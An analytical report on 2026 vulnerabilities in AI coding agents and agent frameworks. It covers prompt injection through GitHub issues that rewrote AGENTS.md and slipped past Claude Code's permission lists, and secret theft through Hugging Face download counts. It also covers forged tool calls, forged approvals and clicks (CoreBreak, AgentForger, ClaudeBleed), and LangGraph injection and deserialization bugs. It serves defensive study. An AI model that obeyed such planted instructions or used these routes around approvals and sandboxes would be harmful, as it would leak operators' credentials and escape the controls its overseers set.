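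Rein Daelman of Aikido reported the same pattern before Meged did, at five or more Fortune 500 companies and in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, which Google patched within four days. Meged added tests of the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) points out that the vendors could therefore not blame a customer's settings. This point is stronger for Claude Code, whose defaults apply to every customer who leaves them alone, than for OpenAI, where the attack depended on how the company had arranged its own pipeline. Other companies are exposed to that attack only if they have built something similar.

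### OpenAI: a valid answer and an altered folder

OpenAI's pipeline looked for duplicates among newly filed issues. It ran Codex twice within one job, the unit of work that GitHub gives to a single runner, and in the same checkout (copy of the project's files). The first pass read the new issue and returned a judgement, which a fixed script checked. The second pass, which had a GitHub token, then ran.

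Projects use a file called AGENTS.md to give coding agents standing instructions, such as how to run the tests. Codex loads this file from its working folder at the start of every run. In Meged's attack, the text of an issue led the first pass to write new instructions into AGENTS.md. The script accepted the judgement, and the second pass loaded the attacker's instructions as if the project's maintainers had written them.

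| Step | Who controlled the input | What the next step relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone files an issue | The attacker | Nothing, since OpenAI expected issues to be untrustworthy |
| 2. The first pass judges the issue and changes AGENTS.md | The attacker, through the issue | The judgement being the only thing this pass left behind |
| 3. The script checks the judgement | The first pass, which had read the attacker's text | A valid judgement meaning that the second pass was safe to start |
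| 4. The second pass loads AGENTS.md | The attacker, through the file | The file still being the maintainers' work |
| 5. The second pass acts with its token | The attacker, through the loaded instructions | Nothing further |

The first pass had two outputs, its answer and the state of the folder, but the script checked only the answer. In one version of the pipeline, the script made sure that it could parse the answer, removed any match between the issue and itself, dropped duplicates and kept at most five matches. The attack could work with a correct answer, which would pass all of these checks. In that version, the second pass ran only when the first had found no usable match, so an empty answer would have been enough to start it. Stricter checks on the answer would not have helped, because even a person who read the issue and worked out the right answer by hand would have approved it.

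The script established that the judgement was fit to use, but the pipeline then wrongly treated that approval as covering the folder too. The virus scanner in the invoice errand had the same problem. OpenAI had handled the stranger's text carefully when it arrived as an issue, but a step later the same person's text came back in AGENTS.md with the authority of the project's own instructions.

Meged reportedly said the first pass had no tools, but a model without tools can only return text, so this cannot be literally true if the pass wrote a file. Most likely, OpenAI gave the pass no additional tools, or told it in the prompt not to use any, while Codex's built-in shell remained available. Reports about the sandbox support this. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, an interview with Meged, describes a default sandbox with a list of protected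 paths. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) attributes the flaw to a mistake in the conditions that determine which files Codex marks as read-only. These write protections would be irrelevant if the first pass could not write files. Telling a model not to use its tools does not remove them, so anyone copying the design should check what the harness permits.

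OpenAI split the pipeline into separate jobs with separate checkouts. The second job now starts with a fresh copy of the repository, so changes the first pass made to its own copy don't affect it. The second pass now receives only the first pass's judgement, which the script had always checked. That judgement could still carry planted instructions if it contained free text, but a label or a few issue numbers leave little room for them.

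OpenAI also added AGENTS.md to the protected files and made the sandbox read-only. Protecting AGENTS.md alone would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but any other file that a later stage treats as instructions or settings would have remained exposed. Separate checkouts protect those files without anyone having to list them. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as untrusted input, and that the researchers warn that companies with similar multi-pass pipelines may still be vulnerable. OpenAI could separate the jobs only in its own pipeline, so other companies have to make that change themselves. Underhill's comparison of the vendors' responses gives no CVE number for this finding.

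This is the clearest workflow-level vulnerability in Meged's study, though it may also involve a component defect. Codex already had a list of protected paths, which covered comparable files such as scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. If AGENTS.md belonged on that list for the same reason, its absence was a component defect, as Mynavi News' wording implies. But the omission did harm only because a pass that read strangers' text shared a folder with a pass that had more authority.

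### Anthropic: three labels and three patches

Anthropic's Claude Code Action lets people call Claude from an issue in a GitHub project. Nobody is present to approve Claude's tool calls, so Anthropic sets defaults for which ones are allowed. Meged found a way to steal the pipeline's secrets, Anthropic patched it, and he found another way using what was still allowed. This happened three times over about three months.

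| Round | What the harness accepted | In what sense this was right | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A permitted Git command that had passed 23 security checks | Its text contained none of the patterns that the checks looked for | Git treated part of the text as the name of a program and ran it |
| 2 | Commands labelled "read-only" | They changed no files | They read secrets outside the project folder, and the pipeline published the output |
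| 3 | A "pre-approved" website | Developers use it for legitimate work | Anyone can publish there, and its public download counts revealed which files the agent had requested |

After the first report, Anthropic removed general access to the shell. Meged then turned to the commands that Claude Code ran without asking because they only read files. A separate rule was supposed to keep these commands inside the project folder, but it didn't cover all of them. A reporting feature copied the results of tool calls into a summary of the run, so a secret the agent read also appeared there. Meged told Help Net Security that "neither decision is wrong alone," referring to approving a command that looks safe and publishing output by default.

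He is only partly right about this round. Publishing a summary and letting the agent read the project's files without asking were reasonable defaults. Letting it read the runner's secrets was a mistake, which a developer could have found by comparing the two lists of commands, without knowing anything about the summary.

The third round is recorded as CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code has a tool for fetching web pages, with a list of sites it may visit without permission. The list included Hugging Face, where developers publish AI models. According to MITRE's CVE record, *Claude Code* (2026), the approval covered every address on the site, including repositories under an attacker's control, and applied even when an operator had restricted the agent's tools. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads and makes the counts public. An attacker who got instructions into the prompt could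 have the agent request particular files, then work out the secret from the counts. Because the agent would have connected only to an approved site and not to the attacker's server, a monitor that checked for connections to unknown addresses would not have detected the leak.

EchoLeak also relied on a list of approved sites. Both lists showed which sites were trustworthy in general, but approval should have depended on whether a stranger could use the site to receive data.

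Meged credits Anthropic with running dozens of checks, and says that each patch closed the specific hole and that the attacks became harder to detect with each round. But he could also tell from the patches what behaviour Anthropic now considered safe, and therefore where to look next. Other researchers were finding gaps in the same product. Microsoft (2026) reported that the component could expose a pipeline's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content. The researcher RyotaK reported about fifty ways around the agent's permission and command controls, according to trackr.live.

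### Google: a restriction that had no effect

Google uses its command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, to sort issues on the agent's own GitHub repository, which has more than 100,000 stars. For such work, the agent can run in a mode that automatically approves every tool call. Google recommended that operators who used this mode on issues from strangers also write a strict list of permitted commands.

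In that mode, Gemini CLI ignored the list. According to Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a setting meant to permit only a harmless command that prints text permitted any command. An operator who followed the advice and reread the settings file would have seen the right restriction, and would have discovered the problem only by trying to run a forbidden command.

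As a second safeguard, Google's harness removed the credentials from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands. Witts reports that this process could still read them from its parent process on the same machine. An attacker who had got past the list could therefore take the project's GitHub token and possibly alter the software that Google's users install. The advisory describes changes to the list and to folder trust but does not mention this separation of processes.

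The same advisory covers a separate flaw in how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a folder. When a person starts Gemini CLI in a new folder, it asks whether to trust the folder before loading any settings from it. When a pipeline started it, it trusted the folder automatically. A pipeline that reviews a stranger's pull request works in a folder containing the stranger's files, which could include settings. SecurityWeek's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* quotes the Novee researchers as saying that Gemini CLI loaded whatever agent configuration it found in the folder without review. Novee explained in an April report, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), that the settings could run commands on the runner before the agent's sandbox had started.

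Google published the advisory on 24 April 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10.0, and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Version 0.39.1 applies the list of commands in the automatic mode and no longer trusts folders by default when it runs unattended. Google warned that this would break some existing pipelines and that others might fail silently. According to The Hacker News, the advisory had no CVE number in April, but Corgea's later database entry, *Gemini CLI*, links it to CVE-2026-12537.

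The new default leaves the operator to decide whether to trust a folder. Google tells operators whose pipelines handle only trusted material to switch folder trust back on. It tells those who handle untrusted material to follow its guidance on hardening the pipeline before doing the same. However, an operator can restore the old behaviour with one setting without doing the hardening.

Google's flaw scored 10.0 and Anthropic's third one 6.0, which overstates the difference between them. The scores come from different versions of the CVSS scale, and Google's covers two flaws. Google's rating is for an attack that needs no account and no action by a user, and that does serious harm beyond the vulnerable program. Anthropic's is for an attack that requires some preconditions, and it counts only the loss of confidential data from Claude Code itself. If that data includes a token that can change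 a project, the attacker can do further damage, but the score excludes damage to other systems. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database differed over EchoLeak on a similar point.

### Whether bounties hide a design fault

Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round. He thinks it was right to pay and says the company treated him well, but he objects to the implication that each payment resolves the problem. A bounty rewards one bug, so a vendor can pay for several in a row and treat each as closed. He argues that when the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design in different ways, the company is recording progress on a problem it still has. He prefers Google's description of its change as an "Update to the Trust Model" because it identifies the fault as one of design.

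The flaw Meged describes is that a harness classifies something as safe early on, and later stages rely on that classification without checking whether it still holds for their purpose. He recommends checking again at the point of use. In Anthropic's second round, for example, the harness would have had to check a command's output again before publishing it, whatever label the command had received. Meged found the pattern at all three vendors and suspects a shared assumption across the industry.

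Three vendors are a small sample, and Meged chose where to look. He also works for a company that tests systems, which would benefit more from discovering an industry-wide design fault than a handful of bugs. Still, three successful attacks in about three months are hard to dismiss as bad luck, especially alongside RyotaK's fifty. Anyone who judged Claude Code's safety by its number of closed reports would have been misled after both the first and second rounds.

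Meged's contrast between the vendors is too simple, however. Anthropic did much more than block one bad command when it removed general shell access. Google published a conventional advisory whose title names two "bypasses", with affected versions and a patch for each. A company can pay for a bug, fix it the same week and redesign the component later. Bounties would do harm only if the payment replaced the redesign, and Meged offers no evidence that this happened at Anthropic.

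### Behaviour that vendors consider intended

A vendor may also leave a reported behaviour unpatched because it does not consider it a vulnerability. When Meged first reported that Claude Code could read files outside the project folder, Anthropic reportedly replied that this was outside its current threat model and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to gain privileges or extract data.

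There is a reasonable argument for this answer. A program that reads a file on a temporary machine harms nobody until the contents leave the machine. Vendors have limited time and need some way to separate annoyances from dangers. Anthropic had also warned in its documentation that attackers might hide instructions in GitHub content and get past its filter, so it had not promised operators that the agent was safe with text from strangers.

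Anthropic's first reply was correct about the harm that reading a file could do by itself, but it did not help much with the agent's actual exposure because it considered only that step. Whether reading a file is harmless depends on every way its contents might get out, and Claude Code had a route that published them automatically. Meged demonstrated the leak, and Anthropic closed that route. The agent could still read the files, and in the third round he found another way to get their contents out.

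Vendors have also answered that the user consented by trusting the folder. Two security firms received this answer, Mindgard for a finding about trust that persists after the user grants it, and Adversa for a finding it named TrustFall. The vendors argue that a coding agent has to load a project's settings to be useful, and that some projects need settings that start programs. Software cannot distinguish a colleague's project from a criminal's, but the developer may know where the folder came from, so the program asks. On this view, a developer who answers yes has accepted the project's code along with its text. If vendors treated the results as a vulnerability, they would have to stop loading settings or ask so often that people stopped reading the question.

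This defence is strongest when a person has just been asked whether to trust a folder whose contents will stay the same. Lasting trust weakens it because the folder may change later. A developer who trusts a project in March has not seen the settings that somebody adds in June. The defence hardly applies in an unattended pipeline. Google's older version did not ask for consent, and under the new one the operator consents in advance to folders that strangers will fill later. Consent would mean more if it covered particular contents and lapsed when they changed, but this would cause more interruptions in projects whose settings change often.

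Vendors also respond differently to the same report. Wiz, a cloud security company, told six of them about a flaw it called GhostApproval, which let a malicious repository make a coding agent act outside its permitted folder. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*.

The classification matters to customers because behaviour that a vendor considers intended may never appear in the CVE list, and administrators who rely on CVE alerts alone would then not know to change anything. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes separate findings, in which text in issues, comments and pull request titles led three vendors' agents to reveal credentials. The article cites VentureBeat as noting that no CVE yet covered this kind of failure, although the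 exposure was critical.

### How much of it was ordinary coding error

Several steps in these attacks exploited a familiar kind of mistake. Gemini CLI failed to apply one of its documented settings. A developer could have found this by permitting one command and trying another, and a patch to one component fixed it without removing anything operators needed, so it was a component defect by the three questions used earlier. Anthropic's mismatched command lists come close to being one too. GMO Flatt Security found a similar mistake in Claude Code Action, where one mode checked that the account starting the agent belonged to a person and another mode did not.

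The official records also use old categories rather than new ones for agents. MITRE's entry for the Hugging Face leak includes an overly permissive list of allowed inputs and a covert storage channel among its weaknesses. The covert channel is unusual in a tool for reading web pages. Google's advisory lists improper input validation and command injection.

Prompt injection was not always necessary. Meged told Help Net Security that it was the delivery mechanism "in every case", but in his April account of the Gemini flaw, an attacker's settings loaded before the sandbox started, so the attack did not depend on manipulating the model. The advisory explains the difference, because the April account concerned folder trust, which it describes as a matter of malicious settings in an untrusted folder. The attack Meged demonstrated in August used the ignored list of commands, the only problem the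 advisory attributes to prompt injection.

Google's flaws had the highest score in the study, but they give the least support to the argument for examining whole workflows. An ignored list of commands is dangerous only in combination with issues from outsiders, just as SQL injection is dangerous only in a form that outsiders can reach. A flaw is not a workflow-level vulnerability merely because an attacker has to be able to reach it. The term fits where the steps would still cause harm even if each did its own job properly, as they largely did in OpenAI's pipeline and in Anthropic's third round.

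Meged advises companies to trace every path by which a later stage with different privileges uses the agent's output or anything else the agent can change. Tracing these paths in OpenAI's pipeline would have quickly led to the shared folder. In Google's pipeline, a reviewer could have stopped at the list of permitted commands and concluded that the operator had restricted the agent correctly. Finding the flaw there required testing whether the restriction worked.

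## Forged tool calls, approvals and clicks

The settings attack on Gemini CLI took effect before the model read anything. In July and August 2026, researchers published several more attacks that worked without making a model disregard its instructions. The attacker supplied a step that normally comes from the model or the user, such as a tool call, an approval or a click, and the software treated it as genuine and acted on it.

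### Where a forged step can enter

In the loop that Bolin describes, the model returns a tool call and the harness runs it. When both happen moments apart in one program, there is good reason to believe that the call came from the model. It is harder to be sure of this when the software saves the conversation, accepts it from another computer, or pauses a run and resumes it later. The tool call is then an entry in a list of messages, and anyone who can add to the list can write an entry that looks the same.

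The software therefore needs to check provenance at three points in the loop. When a request arrives, it should confirm that the user made it. Before running a tool call, it should confirm that the model produced the call in this run. Before acting on an approval, it should confirm that the user gave it for this tool with these arguments.

Instructions to the model cannot replace these checks. Suppose an online shop's support agent has a refund tool, and its system prompt allows refunds only within thirty days of purchase. A customer who can send a finished refund call straight to the harness doesn't have to persuade the model to break the rule, as a customer who can only type text would, because the system prompt affects only what the model writes. A filter on the model's answers would also miss the call, because the model didn't write it. A thirty-day limit in the refund tool's own code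 would still block late refunds.

### CoreBreak

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, found this weakness in software that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel supply for building and running agents. They presented it as CoreBreak at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaws follow one pattern but are separate vulnerabilities, and an attacker needed different access to exploit each one.

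| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | CVE and CVSS 4.0 score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | An account that could call the service | A tool call in the caller's last message | CVE-2026-18830, 8.6 | On AWS's servers, by 31 July 2026 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, confirmation step | A way to add or alter events in the session history | A forged approval | CVE-2026-18236, 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
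| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumable mode | A way to submit structured events as a user, with the mode switched on | A tool call in a user's message | No separate CVE | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
| Vercel's harness packages for Codex and OpenCode | Code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | A request from a program that resembled an approved helper | CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651, 6.3 each | Versions 1.0.29 (Codex) and 1.0.28 (OpenCode), 10 July 2026 |

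AgentCore is an AWS service that runs customers' agents. A program sends it the conversation as a list of messages. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reports that if the last message contained a tool call, AgentCore could run the named tool without calling the model. The program could reach only the tools that the customer had configured for that agent, so an agent without tools was not exposed. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.1 on an older version of the severity scale.

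Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a code library, lets developers mark a sensitive tool as requiring confirmation. ADK then holds any call to that tool until a person approves it. In the Python version, an attacker who could write to the session history could forge the approval. ADK did not compare the approval with the call it was supposed to approve. It also did not check that the tool belonged to the agent or that the tool required confirmation. A forged approval could therefore run a tool that the agent had no authority to use.

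ADK's resumable mode, a newer feature that developers have to switch on, had a separate flaw. It accepted user messages that contained tool calls and could run the tools directly, so an attacker didn't need an approval. Ingber and Ivgi say they found both flaws, and that Google issued a CVE only for the forged approvals because those affected the default configuration. A company that looks up CVE-2026-18236 won't learn about the resumable-mode flaw, although the same update fixes it.

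Vercel's packages let developers run the coding agents Codex and OpenCode in a sandbox while some of their tools, such as those that look up secrets or deploy software, run outside it. A relay carries requests from the sandbox to those tools. It accepted a request if the requesting program's command line contained the path of an approved helper script, a condition that malicious code in the sandbox could meet. The flaw's score of 6.3 is lower than the others. An attacker needed to have code in the sandbox first, but coding agents routinely install packages written by strangers, and the sandbox is meant to contain such code.

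Google's flaw has the highest score, but an attacker could exploit it only in an application that let outsiders influence the session history. An attacker needed only an account with access to the service to exploit AWS's flaw. A company that used both products would have had to check its own set-up to decide which flaw was more urgent. The CVE entries for Vercel's packages are also unreliable. The Hacker News found that the Codex package's entry describes the OpenCode package, and that the other entry gives conflicting information about which version fixes the flaw.

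Ingber and Ivgi sent their demonstration code to the vendors and have not published it, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the attacks. The vendors' fixes are good evidence, though, that the flaws were real. The advisories and CVE records do not indicate whether anyone exploited the flaws before the vendors fixed them.

### How the vendors now check

AWS's remedy is the simplest. Its servers reject any request whose last message contains a tool call, before the request reaches the agent loop. This works because callers of the service don't need to write the agent's next tool call. Google's fix for resumable mode likewise rejects tool calls in messages from users.

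An approval needs a different check because it has to come from outside the model. ADK now looks up the original call in the session history and compares the tool's name and arguments with those in the approval. A user's approval of a small payment therefore cannot authorize a large one. But an attacker who could forge both the call and the approval might still make them match, so developers also have to protect the session history.

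Vercel's relay now requires a one-time authorization. When the model calls a tool, the harness records the tool's name and input. The relay accepts a request only if it exactly matches such a record, and the authorization expires after a short time or a single use. Code in the sandbox can no longer get a request through by resembling the right program, and repeating an earlier request does not work either.

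Vercel had closed a related gap in June 2026, when it changed its main library to guard against approvals forged by the user's side of an application. It credited Anthropic's security team and Claude. The library can now sign approvals cryptographically so the server can recognize the ones it issued, but developers have to turn this on.

These checks establish where a tool call or an approval came from, but not whether the user wanted the result. In the invoice errand, the model produces the call that emails the figures to a stranger, so the call would pass both AWS's and Vercel's checks. ADK would stop it only if the developer had marked the mail tool as sensitive and the user read the request and rejected it.

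### Amazon's position on Strands

AWS fixed AgentCore but left a similar shortcut in the Python version of Strands, its open-source library for building agents. Ingber and Ivgi say AgentCore's harness is built on Strands. On 5 August 2026, The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the code, under the comment "Skip model invocation if the latest message contains ToolUse." A contributor had proposed removing it in April, warning that tool calls injected from outside could run without the model. The project closed the proposal in June without adopting it.

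AWS treats forged tool calls as the customer's responsibility. *Trusted Message History*, a page in the documentation for its Strands Agents library, explains that an agent treats its message history as trusted input, so anyone who can write a tool call at the end of that history can choose which tool the agent runs and with what arguments. The page tells developers to build the history from their own application rather than from anything a caller can influence. Developers who must accept a history from outside should remove tool calls from its end until the last message contains none, since deleting one message may leave another tool call at the end. Even then, forged tool results elsewhere in the history can mislead the model.

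This is defensible because a library cannot check where an application gets its messages, and an application is not exposed if nobody else can write to its stored history. Agents that pause also need a way to resume an unfinished tool call.

Ingber and Ivgi object that AWS changed the documentation but not the code. Their case is stronger, at least about the default. According to The Hacker News, the code already contains a narrower branch that restores a tool call the agent itself saved before an interruption, so resuming a paused run does not seem to require the broader shortcut. In AgentCore, AWS barred callers from supplying tool calls for every customer. A developer who passes a chat history from a web page to Strands may think of it as text and never read the documentation on message history. AWS could make Strands refuse caller-supplied tool calls by default and let the applications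 that need them opt in.

AWS has not published a CVE, a list of affected versions or a patch notice for Strands used on its own, so people who use it that way will not get a CVE alert.

### AgentForger: a link that created an agent

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let a company's employees set up agents by describing them in ordinary language. A conversational builder, itself an AI agent, chooses the tools, connects services such as Outlook or Slack, and sets which actions need approval. Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could contain an opening instruction, which was submitted automatically when the page loaded. An attacker could therefore send instructions to the builder by getting an employee to click on a link. The employee had to be logged in, with access to Workspace Agents and at least one service already connected.

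In Zenity's test, the builder created an agent and attached the services the employee had already connected, so no new consent screen appeared. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask", published the agent and scheduled it to run about every five minutes. It also started a preview, which runs the agent on real accounts. From then on, the agent could check the employee's mailbox for emails from the attacker, carry out the tasks in them and send back the results.

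This type of attack is called cross-site request forgery, in which a link or page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. A forged request usually has one effect, such as changing an email address, but this one created an agent that kept working after the employee closed the page.

Unlike in CoreBreak, a model read the attacker's text. But the text arrived as the user's request, and the builder followed it as it would have followed any employee's request. Even a more cautious model, which might have hesitated to turn off approvals and publish an agent in one go, could not have been sure that something was wrong, because an employee may legitimately ask for both.

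Zenity names two causes, the automatic submission and the builder's ability to change approval settings. Approvals are meant to catch actions the user did not intend, but they cannot do this if the request that starts an action can also turn them off. If changes to approval settings had required a separate confirmation outside the conversation, approvals would still have protected the user after a forged request reached the builder.

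Zenity reported the attack on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity made the attack public on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). Its technical account does not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether the builder can still change approval settings on request.

### A click that no user made

Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension, can read web pages and act in the accounts its user has open. In spring 2026, LayerX disclosed a flaw called ClaudeBleed, which let other extensions give Claude for Chrome any instruction. Claude for Chrome trusted every script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, without checking whether Anthropic or another extension had put it there. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

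Manifold Security then found that other extensions could still start these tasks. Claude for Chrome starts a task when it detects a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the earlier patch limited what could be requested but not who could make the request.

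The attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser with permission to run scripts on claude.ai. Such an extension can already do harm on that site, and the flaw extends its reach to the user's mail and documents. By default, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. Manifold, which found the flaw, rates it 7.7 in this mode and 9.6 if the user has switched on "Act without asking". The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the missing check by unpacking version 1.0.80 of Claude's extension, but its article does not explain how the attacker would obtain what Claude had read, which makes the 9.6 hard to judge.

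Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, which is a poor description because the attacker forges only the click. Anthropic wrote the text of all nine tasks, and the model follows that text.

Manifold also found that the extension's side panel reads its permission mode from its own URL, so a certain URL opens the panel with approvals already off. Anthropic closed the report because only the extension can currently create that URL. If a later bug let another program set the URL, the approval box would no longer protect the user, and the result would resemble AgentForger.

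Anthropic's fix for the false-click flaw remains unconfirmed. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an existing one about ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June, but Manifold found the code unchanged on 7 July. Version 1.0.81 came out on 16 July, but Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* does not confirm whether it fixes the flaw. The Hacker News had found no CVE for the flaw by mid-July.

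On 26 August, Anthropic made the extension generally available to paying customers and added automatic approval of actions. A classifier now compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that do not match, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026). In Anthropic's tests with planted instructions, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when the classifier and another safeguard were on, but those tests do not cover a forged click. If a script can still start the Gmail task, the classifier would compare actions with that task, and reading the user's mail would match it. The classifier could still stop later actions that go beyond the task. Purchases and the sharing of personal data also still need the user's explicit permission, according to Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos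 onglets*.

The same assumption has caused problems elsewhere in Anthropic's products. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* uses a case published in November 2026 to argue that a logged-in web session is not enough by itself to show that the user authorized a command. After ClaudeBleed, LayerX recommended tying each approval to a single action, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Claude in Chrome Extension Vulnerable to Hijacking*. Vercel now does something similar for tool calls.

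### Component defects that break a workflow's rules

Most of these flaws count as component defects under the three questions. ADK's confirmation step and Vercel's relay were meant to block unauthorized calls and failed to. The vendors closed each hole with a local change that left legitimate work intact, and Manifold says that one line of code would do the same for the false click. A tester could also find most of the flaws by testing one component alone, for example by sending AgentCore a message that contained a tool call and watching the tool run. The official records classify Google's and Vercel's flaws as incorrect authorization and AWS's as improper input validation, both established categories.

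Strands shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a component meets its specification. The library's documentation says that it runs a tool call found at the end of the history, so it arguably meets its specification, yet AWS treated nearly the same behaviour in AgentCore as a vulnerability. If meeting the specification were enough, a vendor could resolve a defect just by documenting it. A better test is whether the component guarantees what the workflow needs to be safe. Developers who rely on a system prompt or a filter to control tools need every call to come from the model, and Strands guarantees this only if they protect the history themselves.

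Testers need to understand the workflow to find such flaws, even when the fix is local. The forged calls could use real tool names and valid arguments, so automated scanners would tend to miss them, as they miss business-logic flaws. The tester has to know that only the model may issue a call at that point.

These calls bypass the model, so system prompts and model-level filters have no effect on them, and testing the model with thousands of hostile prompts would not reveal the flaws. A reviewer would have to list every route by which a request can reach a tool and check which ones bypass the model.

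AgentForger is the hardest case to classify because it combined an ordinary web flaw with a deliberate feature. The automatic submission was the flaw, and it had a standard fix. But the builder also lets users change approval settings by conversation, which is harmless as long as every request really comes from the user. This feature became dangerous when a link could submit requests as the user, and it would become dangerous again if an attacker found another way to get text into the builder.

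## Ordinary code defects in agent frameworks

Most companies build an agent's harness on a framework, a code library that supplies the loop, the storage for saved work and the connections to tools. A framework can have the same bugs as any other program. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found many, mostly of kinds that programmers have known for decades. Attackers used some of them to break into servers. These bugs are the strongest reason to keep examining components one at a time, because an analyst can trace every step of a workflow without reading the code that contains the bug.

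### Saved state in LangGraph

LangGraph is a framework from the company LangChain for agents that work through long tasks. Its checkpointer saves the agent's state to a database after each step, so that the agent can resume after an interruption and users can review its history. In *From SQLi to RCE*, Porat (2026) of the security company Check Point showed that an attacker could combine two flaws in the code that handles saved state to run programs on the server.

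One flaw, CVE-2025-67644, is an SQL injection. An application can search the checkpointer's saved states by labels, such as the user's name or the step number. The checkpointer handled the label's value safely but inserted the label's name directly into the database query. An attacker who could choose the name could extend the query to return an extra row with invented contents. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) points out that the attacker did not have to write anything to the database, because the row existed only in the search results.

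The other, CVE-2026-28277, concerns how LangGraph loaded those results. A program saves an object by turning it into a string of bytes, which it later turns back into an object. In LangGraph's format, the bytes could specify a function and an argument, and the loader would call the function with that argument. This helps rebuild complicated objects, but the loader did not limit which functions it would call, so the bytes could specify one that runs system commands. Once the invented row contained such bytes, a search of the agent's history ran the attacker's program without involving the model.

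An application was exposed if its owners hosted LangGraph themselves, used the SQLite database for saved state, and let users write the search filter. Check Point also lists applications that used the Redis database, where Porat found a similar injection flaw (CVE-2026-27022), but his article demonstrates the full attack only with SQLite. LangChain's hosting service uses a different database and was not vulnerable. Porat reports that LangGraph is downloaded more than 50 million times a month, but neither he nor Check Point estimates how many applications met all the conditions.

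Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite injection on 10 December, which broke the chain, and fixed the loader on 5 March 2026. Other researchers had found both flaws independently.

LangChain called the loader flaw a "post-exploitation" issue, according to The Hacker News. An attacker would first have to tamper with the store of saved states, which typical hosted set-ups are designed to prevent. This is a fair description of the loader flaw alone. But with the SQL injection, Porat's attacker only had to run a search to make the store return data that nobody had written to it. LangChain's description became accurate for SQLite users once they had installed the December fix.

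The severity scores have a similar weakness. The injection scored 7.3 and the loader 6.8, both below critical, although together they gave an attacker control of the server. CVSS normally rates each flaw separately, so an administrator who installed updates in order of score could have fixed both late.

Check Point concludes that testers catch individual bugs but miss chains. Its own case supports this only weakly, since several people found the bugs individually and a patch to one of them broke the chain. Both bugs are component defects by the three questions used earlier, because each part failed to perform its own function and LangChain could fix each without taking anything away from users. The harm depended on the combination, but that is also true of many pairs of ordinary bugs.

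### Eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks

Porat and his colleague Shahar Tal presented a wider set of findings at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026, in a session that Straiker (2026) lists under the title "No tools required". According to morphic, which draws on The Register's report, they discussed eleven vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK. The kinds of bug were familiar:

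- unsafe loading of saved data, as in LangGraph
- server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach directly
- path traversal, in which a file name leads outside the folder it should stay in
- use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released

In Claroty's interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal gives larger totals of 21 reported findings and 12 CVE numbers. The difference is probably at least partly because his list also includes Cloudflare, the subject of a separate talk.

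These bugs were worth looking for because a bug in the framework can affect an agent that has no tools at all. Earlier attacks on agents often depended on a particular badly built tool. Tal says that in LangChain, an attacker only had to get the agent to save a piece of harmless-looking data and load it again. A prompt injection filter would have been unlikely to block the text, because it contained no suspicious instruction.

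CrewAI's bug came from a PDF-reading library. CrewAI's developers called a function that extracts text and, in Tal's view, did not realize that it also processed images, fonts and compressed data. The parser had a weakness that he dates to 2005. An attacker needed only to get the agent to open a document. An analyst tracing the workflow would mark that document as a source, thinking of the instructions it might contain, but would probably not ask what happens when the parser unpacks a font.

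The attack on Microsoft's framework needed both a manipulated model and a faulty loader. One user's planted instructions put harmful data into a saved checkpoint. When another user rewound the session, the framework loaded the data and ran the attacker's code on the server. A safe loader would prevent this attack, so the flaw is a component defect. But a tester who examined only the loader might have dismissed the flaw, as LangChain dismissed its own, by reasoning that outsiders can't write to the store. The tester also had to know that text from one user could reach a checkpoint that another user would load. Tal says that Microsoft replaced its whole method of saving and loading. Microsoft also paid a $10,000 bounty but issued no CVE, because the framework was not yet generally available. As morphic notes, a flaw in a pre-release product is not evidence that many companies were exposed.

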